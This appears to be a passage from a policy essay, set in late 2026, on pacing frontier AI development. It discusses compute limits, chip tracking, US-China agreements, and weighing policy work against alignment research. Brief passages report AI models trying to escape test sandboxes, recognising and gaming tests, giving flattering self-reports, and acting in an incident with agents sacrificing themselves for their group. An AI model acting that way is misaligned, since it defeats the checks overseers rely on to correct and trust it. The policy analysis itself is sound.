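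Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from the limited lead. Amodei wants to use the lead to make development safer without halting it, and warns against letting authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that only an international agreement could provide that much time.

### Would progress jump when the limits end?

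A slowdown can leave companies with spare chips and untested ideas that they all use at once when it ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, capabilities can jump this way only if the limit on development ends suddenly, through repeal or evasion, and companies can catch up to where they would have been without it.

The 100-unit company could meet the first condition easily. It would still have the 95 units it uses for customers and safety work, and could move most of them back to capability research if the rule ended overnight. But this would only restore its earlier speed. To catch up to where it would have been without the limit, it would have to progress faster than it otherwise would have, for instance by using data and ideas it had saved up or new chips it had bought in the meantime. Some research also takes time regardless of compute, because each experiment depends on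 the results of the last.

The danger is greater after a complete halt than after a partial slowdown. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) regards halting AI development and resuming later in a worse position as a blunder, but views pacing that a government can speed up or slow down more favorably. Raising the limits in steps would avoid a planned sudden end to the restrictions, but it would not help if a new administration repealed the law or a company found a way around it.

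### Incumbents and delayed benefits

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei runs the company that would gain from freezing the race in its current order. Karpf was writing shortly after the September essay, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was, in his view, winning. He agrees that an unregulated race is the worst arrangement, but his main objection is to letting the industry police itself.

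Limiting every company to the same percentage of its compute for capability research can protect the largest companies, even when a government sets the limit. Under a 5% limit, a company with 1,000 units of compute can use 50 for capability research, while a competitor with 100 units can use only 5 and can no longer catch up by devoting nearly all its compute to research. Exempting companies below the frontier would help, but it would also give the leaders a reason to move research into smaller firms. A percentage limit gives officials less opportunity for favouritism than a risk ceiling, because everyone can see whether the same number applies to each company.

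Slower development would also delay some benefits. Amodei has personal reasons to take that delay seriously, because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. IFP lists economic growth and new cures among the possible losses. The usual reply is that compute shares would make existing AI more widely available. In the 100-unit example, customers' share rises from 19 to 70. That increase could speed up useful work with current models, but it would not make up for discoveries that require a more capable model.

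Some people fear that a society that stopped AI development would never restart it. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers this unlikely, since people would hardly forget a technology as valuable as its supporters expect AI to be. Setting a fixed end date and requiring a public vote to extend the limit would reduce the risk further.

### Competition law and missing powers

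If the leading companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they could break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between rivals to delay better products could easily be challenged under it. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company can avoid the problem by slowing down alone, as Anthropic has done, but this gives its competitors time to catch up, so the company is unlikely to slow down much. A law that imposes the same limit on each company would achieve more without requiring an agreement between them.

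The AI Futures Project says the US government could already require pacing, with little set-up time. That is plausible in practice, but the legal basis is much weaker. The powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June concern foreigners and exports, and none clearly covers research by American staff. The project concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and an agency that can compel audits may need it too. The project mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, as a possible way to control the supply of compute. Congress wrote that law mainly to secure production, so a company ordered to do less research would have good reason to sue.

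California may act before Congress. In December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of compute that companies use for frontier research and make them wait before using new models in that research. Both rules would apply from April 1, 2027, to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but find serious gaps. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. Companies could avoid the waiting period by doing their research with models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, which may soon be better than the older, larger models they would otherwise have to use. Independent checks on how companies divide their compute would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

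## Keeping an international limit possible

A country can slow AI development alone only for as long as its lead lasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. A longer limit has to cover every country that could build frontier models.

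No major government was proposing such a limit in late 2026, but even a government that is undecided or opposed can keep open the option of agreeing to one later. Barnett defines the aim as ensuring that major governments could still restrict frontier development enough if they came to think that continuing it posed unacceptable risks. Most of the preparation is also useful to a government that only wants to slow or steer development, because that too requires knowing what large groups of chips are being used for.

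### How governments could lose the option

Under the plan that Barnett wants to keep available, states would ban training above a compute limit, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would weaken the limit, and let rival states check their compliance. *The Closing Window* lists fifteen developments, in four groups, that could make the plan unworkable, and judges how hard each would be to undo.

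| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they cannot track new ones | Operators find ways to evade monitoring |
| The compute limit | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need much less training compute | Developers learn to train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | |
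| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; its weights get out; a model that can survive and copy itself gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI progress; power spreads to more countries, or the US and China fight | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations |

All five developments in the "almost impossible" column involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and move, so governments have a better chance of recovering from mistakes involving chips.

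A limit on training is much easier to enforce than a limit on inference. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few can run the finished model. Until someone trains a dangerous model, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres, but afterwards they would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it. Deleting the model would not remove the need for this monitoring, because developers save many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

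This change may already have begun. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build one that causes catastrophe directly. Experts disagree about whether any current model meets this definition, but OpenAI has released one that it rates High for self-improvement. If a model does meet the definition when states agree on a limit, they will have to monitor inference as well, at least at the company that built it.

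### Tracking chips and controlling exports

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls it indisputable that people are diverting AI chips to unauthorised countries, including China, though its *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) says nobody knows how many. Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that black-market dealers in China were trading banned Nvidia chips worth $1 billion or more. Smuggled chips matter to a future agreement because they leave inspectors no reliable sales records to follow.

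The US could keep better records of controlled chips at little cost. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US export bureau require companies to report every export, re-export and change of ownership of these chips. The bureau could do this under its existing powers. Barnett would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips through the cloud. Small companies would still get computing power, but the hardware would stay in a few large places that inspectors could visit.

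The United States tightened its export controls on November 16, 2026. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for US licences to buy the most advanced chips, because officials think chips sold there are more likely than usual to end up in China. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. It exempts systems for online retailers and social media companies, and it repeals a global licensing rule from the Biden administration that the Commerce Department had already stopped enforcing.

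Controls on chip-making machines protect the concentrated supply chain for AI chips, which would be harder to rebuild. A handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, using equipment and memory from a handful of suppliers, so an inspectorate could count new chips as they leave the factory. Barnett wants governments to let this equipment spread only to countries likely to accept inspection later. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), Bloomberg reported on December 8 that the House version of the annual defence bill included three bills on chips and chip-making machines, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

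### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, one of the three, would require exported chips to carry some means of showing whether anyone has diverted them. The strictest option is a timed signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the delay shows how far away the chip could be. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out China, since even the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A 20-millisecond round trip allows up to 3,000 kilometres, which doesn't rule out China. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so the check works as long as nobody can copy the chip's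 identity.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

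Transformer cites research suggesting that the software update might cost less than a million dollars. The whole system also needs servers, staff and physical inspections to follow up leads, and CSET expects its cost to be "non-trivial" but feasible. CSET thinks location checks would help catch smugglers and raise smugglers' costs, but that policymakers have given too little attention to the checks' shortcomings.

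The bill is a better tool against smuggling than a basis for a treaty. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. That version also lets the department choose "periodic" audits instead of timed signals, and a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips back. Barnett wants trackers that are always on and chips that stop working if they cannot confirm their location. But CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill by pointing out that it does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip. The bill also applies only to chips abroad. Most AI chips are in American data centres, so it would give China almost no assurance about American development.

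### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are doing. Under most proposals, companies would declare how they use their large clusters. Inspectors would check those declarations and look for undeclared clusters.

Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a small group of chips can run inference, such as answering a user's question, by itself. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between small groups of chips, which would make large training runs very slow but still allow inference. They could also rerun a random sample of a company's logged work on trusted machines and compare the results. But developers are learning to train with less communication between chips, and in some methods a model generates most of its training data through inference,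 so training may become harder to distinguish from inference.

Barnett describes the existing work as early and says it must advance beyond prototypes until it can withstand attack by a state. Governments could fund this research now without committing to any limit. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly argues that research now can reduce the cost of a later agreement and the security concerns it raises. Harack expects some rules to remain very hard to verify, especially detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

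### The US-Chinese incident channel

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both governments, which scheduled the next exchange for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that there was no formal AI agreement.

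US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Presidents Trump and Xi met again on November 19, in Shenzhen, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is unclear what the guardrails are. Neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange took place.

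A government can use the channel only to pass on what it knows. OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own models until at least nine days after it began, so before then American officials could not have warned China that an American model was responsible. The channel would be more useful if companies had to report such incidents to their governments quickly and both sides had agreed beforehand which ones to share. IFP also wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare verification measures, so that they can cooperate if they need to. Barnett suggests exchanging the locations of major data centres, which would build trust and give each side a list to check.

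### Two designs for a joint limit

Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, have written the text of an international agreement, and *The Closing Window* is based on their plan. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence built with current methods as likely to cause human extinction. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a rival design, *AI 2040*, as a detailed fictional history called Plan A. It presents this history as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the history, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

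| | Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Plan A (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades | Slow progress enough for alignment research to keep ahead |
| Training | Banned above 10^24 operations; needs approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 | Rapid growth in the early 2030s; a pause in the mid-2030s, when models match human geniuses |
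| Chips | More than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities | 98.5% tracked, in audited sites |
| Research | Bans on work that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Slower algorithmic progress, with ideas open to the public |
| Control | A council led by the United States and China, with room for other states | Joint US-Chinese regulation |

The draft agreement sets a very low training limit, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times as much compute as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but frontier companies would have to stop almost all their work on new general-purpose ones. Scher and colleagues chose a strict limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They propose to reach it in stages,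 starting with transparency and measures to build confidence.

Under Plan A, companies would continue to build stronger models with more compute, while regulators tried to slow the discovery of better algorithms. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan assumes that secret computing on a dangerous scale will not become feasible for about ten years. In a discussion of the announcement, one critic predicted that researchers who remained free to share ideas would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting such communication would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims. It also said that Plan S, a stricter variant in its scenario, might be better than Plan A. One contributor to the scenario prefers heavy restrictions on the supply of compute,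 which would also slow algorithmic progress and might gain 15 to 30 years.

The two designs differ on what is safe to leave running. Plan A depends on regulators recognising when models approach the danger level and stopping them in time. The draft agreement avoids most of that problem by stopping early, but it gives up far more of AI's benefits, and governments would have to act before they have seen the worst dangers.

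### What share of chips inspectors must find

Plan A's target of tracking 98.5% of advanced AI chips could still leave a large number untracked. If there were 20 million of these chips in the world, 300,000 would be untracked, at least three times as many as Barnett estimates it takes to train a frontier model.

Under Plan A this may be tolerable. The monitored companies would have about 66 times as much compute as all the missing chips combined, so a secret project would probably stay well behind them. Under the draft agreement, the legal frontier does not advance, so a secret project only has to exceed a fixed limit. If an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 1,000 of them could reach 10^24 operations in about 23 days. Those 1,000 chips would be one in every 20,000, far too few to find by counting sales. Scher and colleagues therefore also rely on other methods, including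 intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

Estimates of how long the verification technology would take to develop are uncertain. The summary of Plan A gives one to two years. Harack expects that verifying rules for data centres could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort and purpose-built hardware. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist.

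Even on the shorter estimate, a full effort that began in December 2026 would finish between December 2027 and December 2028. The AI Futures Project now thinks an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. An agreement made before such an AI arrives would have to start with cruder methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed access to their data centres. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power was off. This would need very little technology, but everyone would lose the use of AI running on those chips.

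### How long a fixed compute limit holds

A compute limit weakens as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a capability needs *C* operations today, the limit is *L*, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the limit keeps that capability out of reach for log(*C*/*L*) / log(*r*) years.

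The table applies this to the draft agreement's limit of 10^24.

| Training the capability needs today | If the requirement falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-R1) | 15 months | 4 months |
| 10^26 | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 10^27 | 6.3 years | 20 months |

A limit that lasts six years on the slow estimate therefore lasts less than two on the fast one. Regulators could lower the limit every year, but they would gradually have to monitor smaller projects. To keep the same capabilities out of reach for five years at the 3-fold rate, they would have to divide the limit by 243. The ban would then begin at about 4 × 10^21 operations, a level that the draft agreement does not regulate at all.

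The cap on unmonitored clusters weakens in the same way. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. After 15 months of progress at 3-fold per year, they could achieve the same result in one year of training.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the compute needed about 7-fold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Regulators would have little warning of another such invention. Scher and colleagues give this as their main reason for restricting research as well as training. Past rates of progress come from a period when research was unrestricted and compute was growing fast, so an agreement that limited both would probably slow progress. Nobody knows by how much, and AI systems that can do research would make restrictions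 on human researchers much less effective.

### Would states accept inspection?

States may refuse to let rivals into their data centres, some of which do military work. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Satellite images, electricity records and sales documents could also reveal a good deal without a visit. Data centres are still a harder case than nuclear sites, because a missile has one purpose while the same chips can serve hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies. An inspection could therefore expose much that is unrelated to a violation.

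Friedman doubts that any technology can make such an agreement "trustless", as Plan A's supporters describe it. Each side would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but it gives a state no reason to keep the rule once its leaders or its relative power change. The designers could answer that verification only has to give others enough warning to respond. The amount of warning depends on the design. Scher and colleagues' plan would leave existing chips in place to let people keep using AI, so a country that left the agreement could restart quickly. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

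### Do export controls spoil the trust a treaty needs?

The November chip rule came three days before Trump met Xi. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as one of several tests of a fragile détente. Disputes over AI chips remained unresolved after the meeting (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The two leaders still agreed on guardrails, so the controls did not prevent all cooperation.

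Controls may do more lasting harm by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry, outside any supply chain that Americans can track. Location checks could have a similar effect. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace that they could backfire if the goal is American supremacy in AI, and foreign buyers might well prefer chips without trackers. But abandoning controls would not solve the problem, because unrestricted sales would also leave many more chips untracked.

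A government that wants to keep a treaty possible could say which of its controls it would relax in return for inspections, and offer to have its own chips tracked on the same terms. Controls meant to keep a rival permanently behind give that rival no reason to accept inspections.

### Could monitoring tools serve repression?

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse parts of their plan, such as centralised computing and the tracking of researchers. They argue that superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom, because it might give one to ten people unrivalled power. To limit abuse, they propose control by several states, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their answer will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is fairly close.

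Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* makes the more practical reply that regulators only need to watch large clusters of specialised chips, not personal devices. The largest successful training run spread across separate locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it still used specialised chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble secretly.

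That reply weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute required falls 3-fold a year, the share of the world's devices needed to match today's frontier models falls to between 0.2% and 0.4% in three years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that without limits on research, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. Their research restrictions are meant to prevent this, but they would also threaten liberty, because governments would interview thousands or tens of thousands of researchers about their work and forbid some lines of inquiry. Counting chips in a data centre requires no comparable power over individuals, so a government can begin that part of the preparation without deciding whether it would ever accept the rest.

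## Choosing between policy work and technical alignment research

People who want to reduce the danger from an approaching capability threshold have limited money, staff and political attention. They can spend these on policy levers or on making the models themselves safe. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, offers a way to compare the two by naming three abilities that a society needs in order to develop AI safely:

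- safety progress, the ability to build more capable AI without causing a catastrophe
- risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is
- capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it

Technical alignment research mainly contributes to safety progress, and policy work mainly contributes to restraint. Risk evaluation needs both, because researchers have to design the tests and a law or contract has to let outsiders run them. Some technical work, such as building tools to verify a treaty, also supports restraint.

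Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that companies may need more time than competition gives them to make the next generation of AI safe. If they do, a plan that doesn't include restraint on AI development will fail. But Carlsmith disagrees with campaigners who want the AI safety community to largely give up technical work, because restraint will be hard to sustain for decades and someone has to do that work in the time it provides.

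### What each kind of work changes

| | Technical alignment research | Policy work |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | How models behave and how well developers can check them | Which models companies build, when, and who can use them |
| How soon | Weeks if a company can add a method to its existing training; unknown for unsolved problems | Hours for a prepared emergency stop; a year or more for a law; years for a treaty |
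| How durably | Nobody can repeal a published method, but it may fail on a more capable model | Until someone repeals or evades the rule, or a rival catches up |
| Dangers covered | Mainly loss of control | Loss of control, misuse, theft and reckless competition |
| How it can backfire | It may speed up capability research or encourage rivals to take more risk | It may concentrate power, help a less careful rival or provoke a political backlash |

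Alignment research does little against deliberate misuse, since an obedient model will also help a malicious user and anyone who has the weights can remove its safeguards. A rule that requires screening of DNA orders still works when a model helps such a user. But laws can't make a model trustworthy. A limit on training only postpones the problem of how to do that, and lifting the limit is safe only if researchers have solved it.

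The two fields also differ in how much AI can help with them. AI systems may soon do much of the alignment research, if people can trust their results. Carlsmith thinks restraint is harder for AI to speed up because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. A person whose skills suit either field therefore has some reason to choose policy.

Carlsmith worries most about international forms of restraint, which could centralise control over AI or let authoritarian states gain ground. Any limit also becomes harder to maintain as algorithms improve.

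Difficulty alone is a poor reason to dismiss restraint, though. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people apply a double standard when they respond to huge obstacles in technical alignment with enthusiasm for huge efforts, but treat obstacles to slowing AI as reasons not to try.

### How much a delay is worth

A simple way to compare faster research with delay is to count the alignment work done before an AI system crosses the threshold. Suppose that alignment researchers do one unit of work a month and that the crossing is *T* months away. They will do *T* units by then. If more staff and better tools make them *k* times as fast, they will do *kT* units. If a policy instead delays the crossing by *D* months, they will do *T* + *D*, and with both changes they will do *k*(*T* + *D*). The table assumes that *T* is 12.

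| Research speed | No delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| 1.5 times | 18 | 27 | 36 | 54 |
| 2 times | 24 | 36 | 48 | 72 |

If 12 months remain and researchers complete one unit of work a month, a policy that buys a 12-month delay adds 12 units, as does doubling the speed of research. Doing both adds 36, because the faster researchers also work through the extra year. Success in policy work therefore makes technical research more valuable, and vice versa.

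If the threshold is *T* months away, delaying it by *D* months is worth as much as multiplying research speed by 1 + *D*/*T*. A six-month delay is worth as much as doubling research speed if the threshold is six months away, but only as much as a 17% speed-up if it is three years away.

The model leaves out the delay before either option takes effect and the possibility that alignment research also improves capabilities. If an organisation needs six months to hire and train the people who will double its speed, it does 18 units of work in the year instead of 24. A law that comes into force after AI systems cross the threshold adds no time for research. If doubling the speed of alignment research brought the threshold forward from 12 months to 9, researchers would also do 18 units.

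The model also gives every month of work equal value, but Amodei compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If a month of work on models near the threshold is worth three months on today's, a four-month delay near the threshold is worth as much as a year's delay now. This favours slowing down late, although a government that aims for the last few months may miss them. If a halt also stopped the experiments that alignment researchers need and halved their speed, a 12-month delay would add only 6 units.

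Some problems may not be solvable with more time alone. They may require an idea that no amount of steady work will produce, or appear only in models already too dangerous to study. In either case, more research and a temporary delay would both fail, and the only protection would be to stay below the threshold until someone found a different approach.

Waiting also has risks. Gan distinguishes the risk that builds up each month while people use a model from the risk that comes with each increase in capability, however slowly it arrives. Slowing development prolongs the first and leaves the second unchanged, but it gives researchers time to learn how to reduce both. In Gan's model, companies should do more of the safety work early, because what they learn helps reduce all later risks. The case for early work is weaker if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve, which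 Amodei expects.

Gan finds it better to take compute for safety from customers than from capability research, assuming that capability research uses half of a company's compute. If that share is above about 64%, customers lose fewer services when the compute comes from capability research instead. Gan reports that, according to one frontier company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. For that company, slowing capability research may be the better way to free up compute for safety.

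### How much time alignment needs

Whether any of these amounts is enough depends on how much work alignment requires. Suppose it requires 36 units and 12 months are left. Researchers could reach 36 by tripling their speed, by gaining a two-year delay, or by doubling their speed and gaining six months. If it requires 10 units, they need neither more speed nor more time. If it requires 200, no domestic slowdown will be enough.

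Amodei, who highly values an extra year or two of alignment work, wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. If 12 months remain and research continues at normal speed, Amodei's extra year or two would allow 24 to 36 months of research in total, while a ten-year delay, like the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would allow 132.

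This disagreement is partly about how much risk is acceptable. Lifland wants developers to know "with high confidence" how to build a dangerous kind of AI safely before they build it. A year of work that cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 5% would still fall far short of that standard.

Others hope companies can manage without a delay. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes using about half a dozen "bumpers", separate checks that let developers notice a failed attempt to align a model and try again. According to the post, no model of the relevant ability should be able to defeat all of them at once. The post describes this approach as largely giving up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety, but recommends it as the best available option if progress stays fast.

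The approach's strength depends on whether the checks fail independently. If each of six checks misses a misaligned model 20% of the time and the misses are independent, all six miss it about once in 16,000 cases. If one skill, such as recognising tests, lets a misaligned model pass every check in 5% of cases, the combined failure rate is at least 5%. Repeated attempts increase the risk. A developer that produced 14 misaligned models in a row, each with a 5% chance of passing, would have a slightly better than even chance of approving at least one. According to the post, using the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them.

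Even a delay that works has a downside, because safe and very capable AI might prevent many deaths. Carlsmith discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which considers only people alive today and concludes that even a perfectly run slowdown would usually benefit them for a few years at most. In that analysis, the case for waiting depends mainly on how quickly the risk falls each year, and a high initial risk does not by itself justify a long delay.

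Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

For example, suppose that misaligned AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of delay halves the remaining risk. The fourth year reduces the risk by 1.25 percentage points and the fifth by about 0.6, so by the 0.75% standard the delay should last four years. If each year removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, the delay should last ten years. By the 0.1% standard, which counts the survival of civilisation instead of the lives of people now alive, the delays should last seven and 29 years respectively. Faster alignment research can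 therefore justify a shorter delay, as long as the research is reducing the risk.

### Where alignment stood in late 2026

Developers made some measurable progress in 2026. In November, Pogorelec reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to get around the limits of its isolated test environment less often than earlier models did. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" for alignment researchers.

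The Hugging Face incident showed how much work remained. Amodei emphasises that agents sacrificed themselves for their group's success. In this view, only their limited abilities kept the damage small. Other companies had similar incidents, so one company's carelessness does not fully explain the problem.

Better test results are hard to interpret because many models now recognise tests. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 40% of tests and its successor in 4%. The successor may really misbehave a tenth as often. But it would also score 4% if it recognised 90% of the tests, behaved perfectly in those and misbehaved in 40% of the rest, and then its conduct in real use may not have improved. A developer can tell these cases apart only with tests that the model cannot recognise, or with good records of real use. Those records may also become less informative, since AISI found that models are becoming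 harder to monitor.

The same difficulty affects plans to have AI do alignment research. Researchers who relied on reports as flattering as those in Epoch AI's experiment could think they had doubled their speed when they had mostly produced work that someone still had to check. Automated alignment research will save a lot of time only if checking a result is much faster than producing it.

### How competition can cancel a safety gain

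A better safety method can fail to make AI safer if companies respond by taking more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team also has a level of enmity *e* towards the others, ranging from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

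If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

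Reducing hostility helps a great deal in this model, but knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a competitor close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. This is a reason to share some information about unreleased models with regulators but not with competitors. But secrecy has dangers too. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a team that overestimates its rival may take too much risk, while one that learns it is far behind may drop out.

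Trager and four co-authors later modeled what happens when safety methods improve, which Armstrong and colleagues do not consider. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains the model. In the model, companies face a trade-off between safety and performance, and a new safety method lets them build an equally capable system at less risk. They can keep all of the added safety or give up some of it to build a more capable system and beat their rivals.

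Suppose a company's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a new method halves that risk. If the company then builds a more powerful system with an 8% risk, it has given up three of the five points it gained. In the model, competition can erase the gain. It can even leave the total risk higher than before, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

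Safety improvements still reduce risk if companies are already working at the limit of performance, because taking more risk would not improve performance further. Small improvements may therefore help most with reckless companies, while somewhat careful ones may use them to move faster. Nobody has measured how strongly AI companies respond to safety improvements by taking more risk.

A government that wants safety research to reduce risk should consider, when choosing how to slow development, that companies may respond to better safety methods by speeding up. If the government sets a ceiling on risk, a company with a better method can speed up until it reaches the ceiling again. A fixed limit on research compute leaves the company much less room to speed up, so more of the method's benefit goes toward reducing risk.

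Policy has a further role in other models, such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same resources among more companies makes the race faster and more dangerous, and if the market is large enough, companies race even when they expect winning to leave them worse off. But UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that, in the same model, a company that credibly commits to moving more slowly leads its rivals to slow down too.

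Carlsmith similarly thinks that countries may be less trapped in a race than people assume. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the country values a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at 40, a shared future at 70, and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 63 and rushing is worth 50. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 16 and rushing, with an even chance of winning, is worth 33. Each country would then want to do whatever it expects the other to do, so diplomacy that changes expectations could be very valuable, though it would achieve little with a government that does not believe in the danger.

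### Money and people

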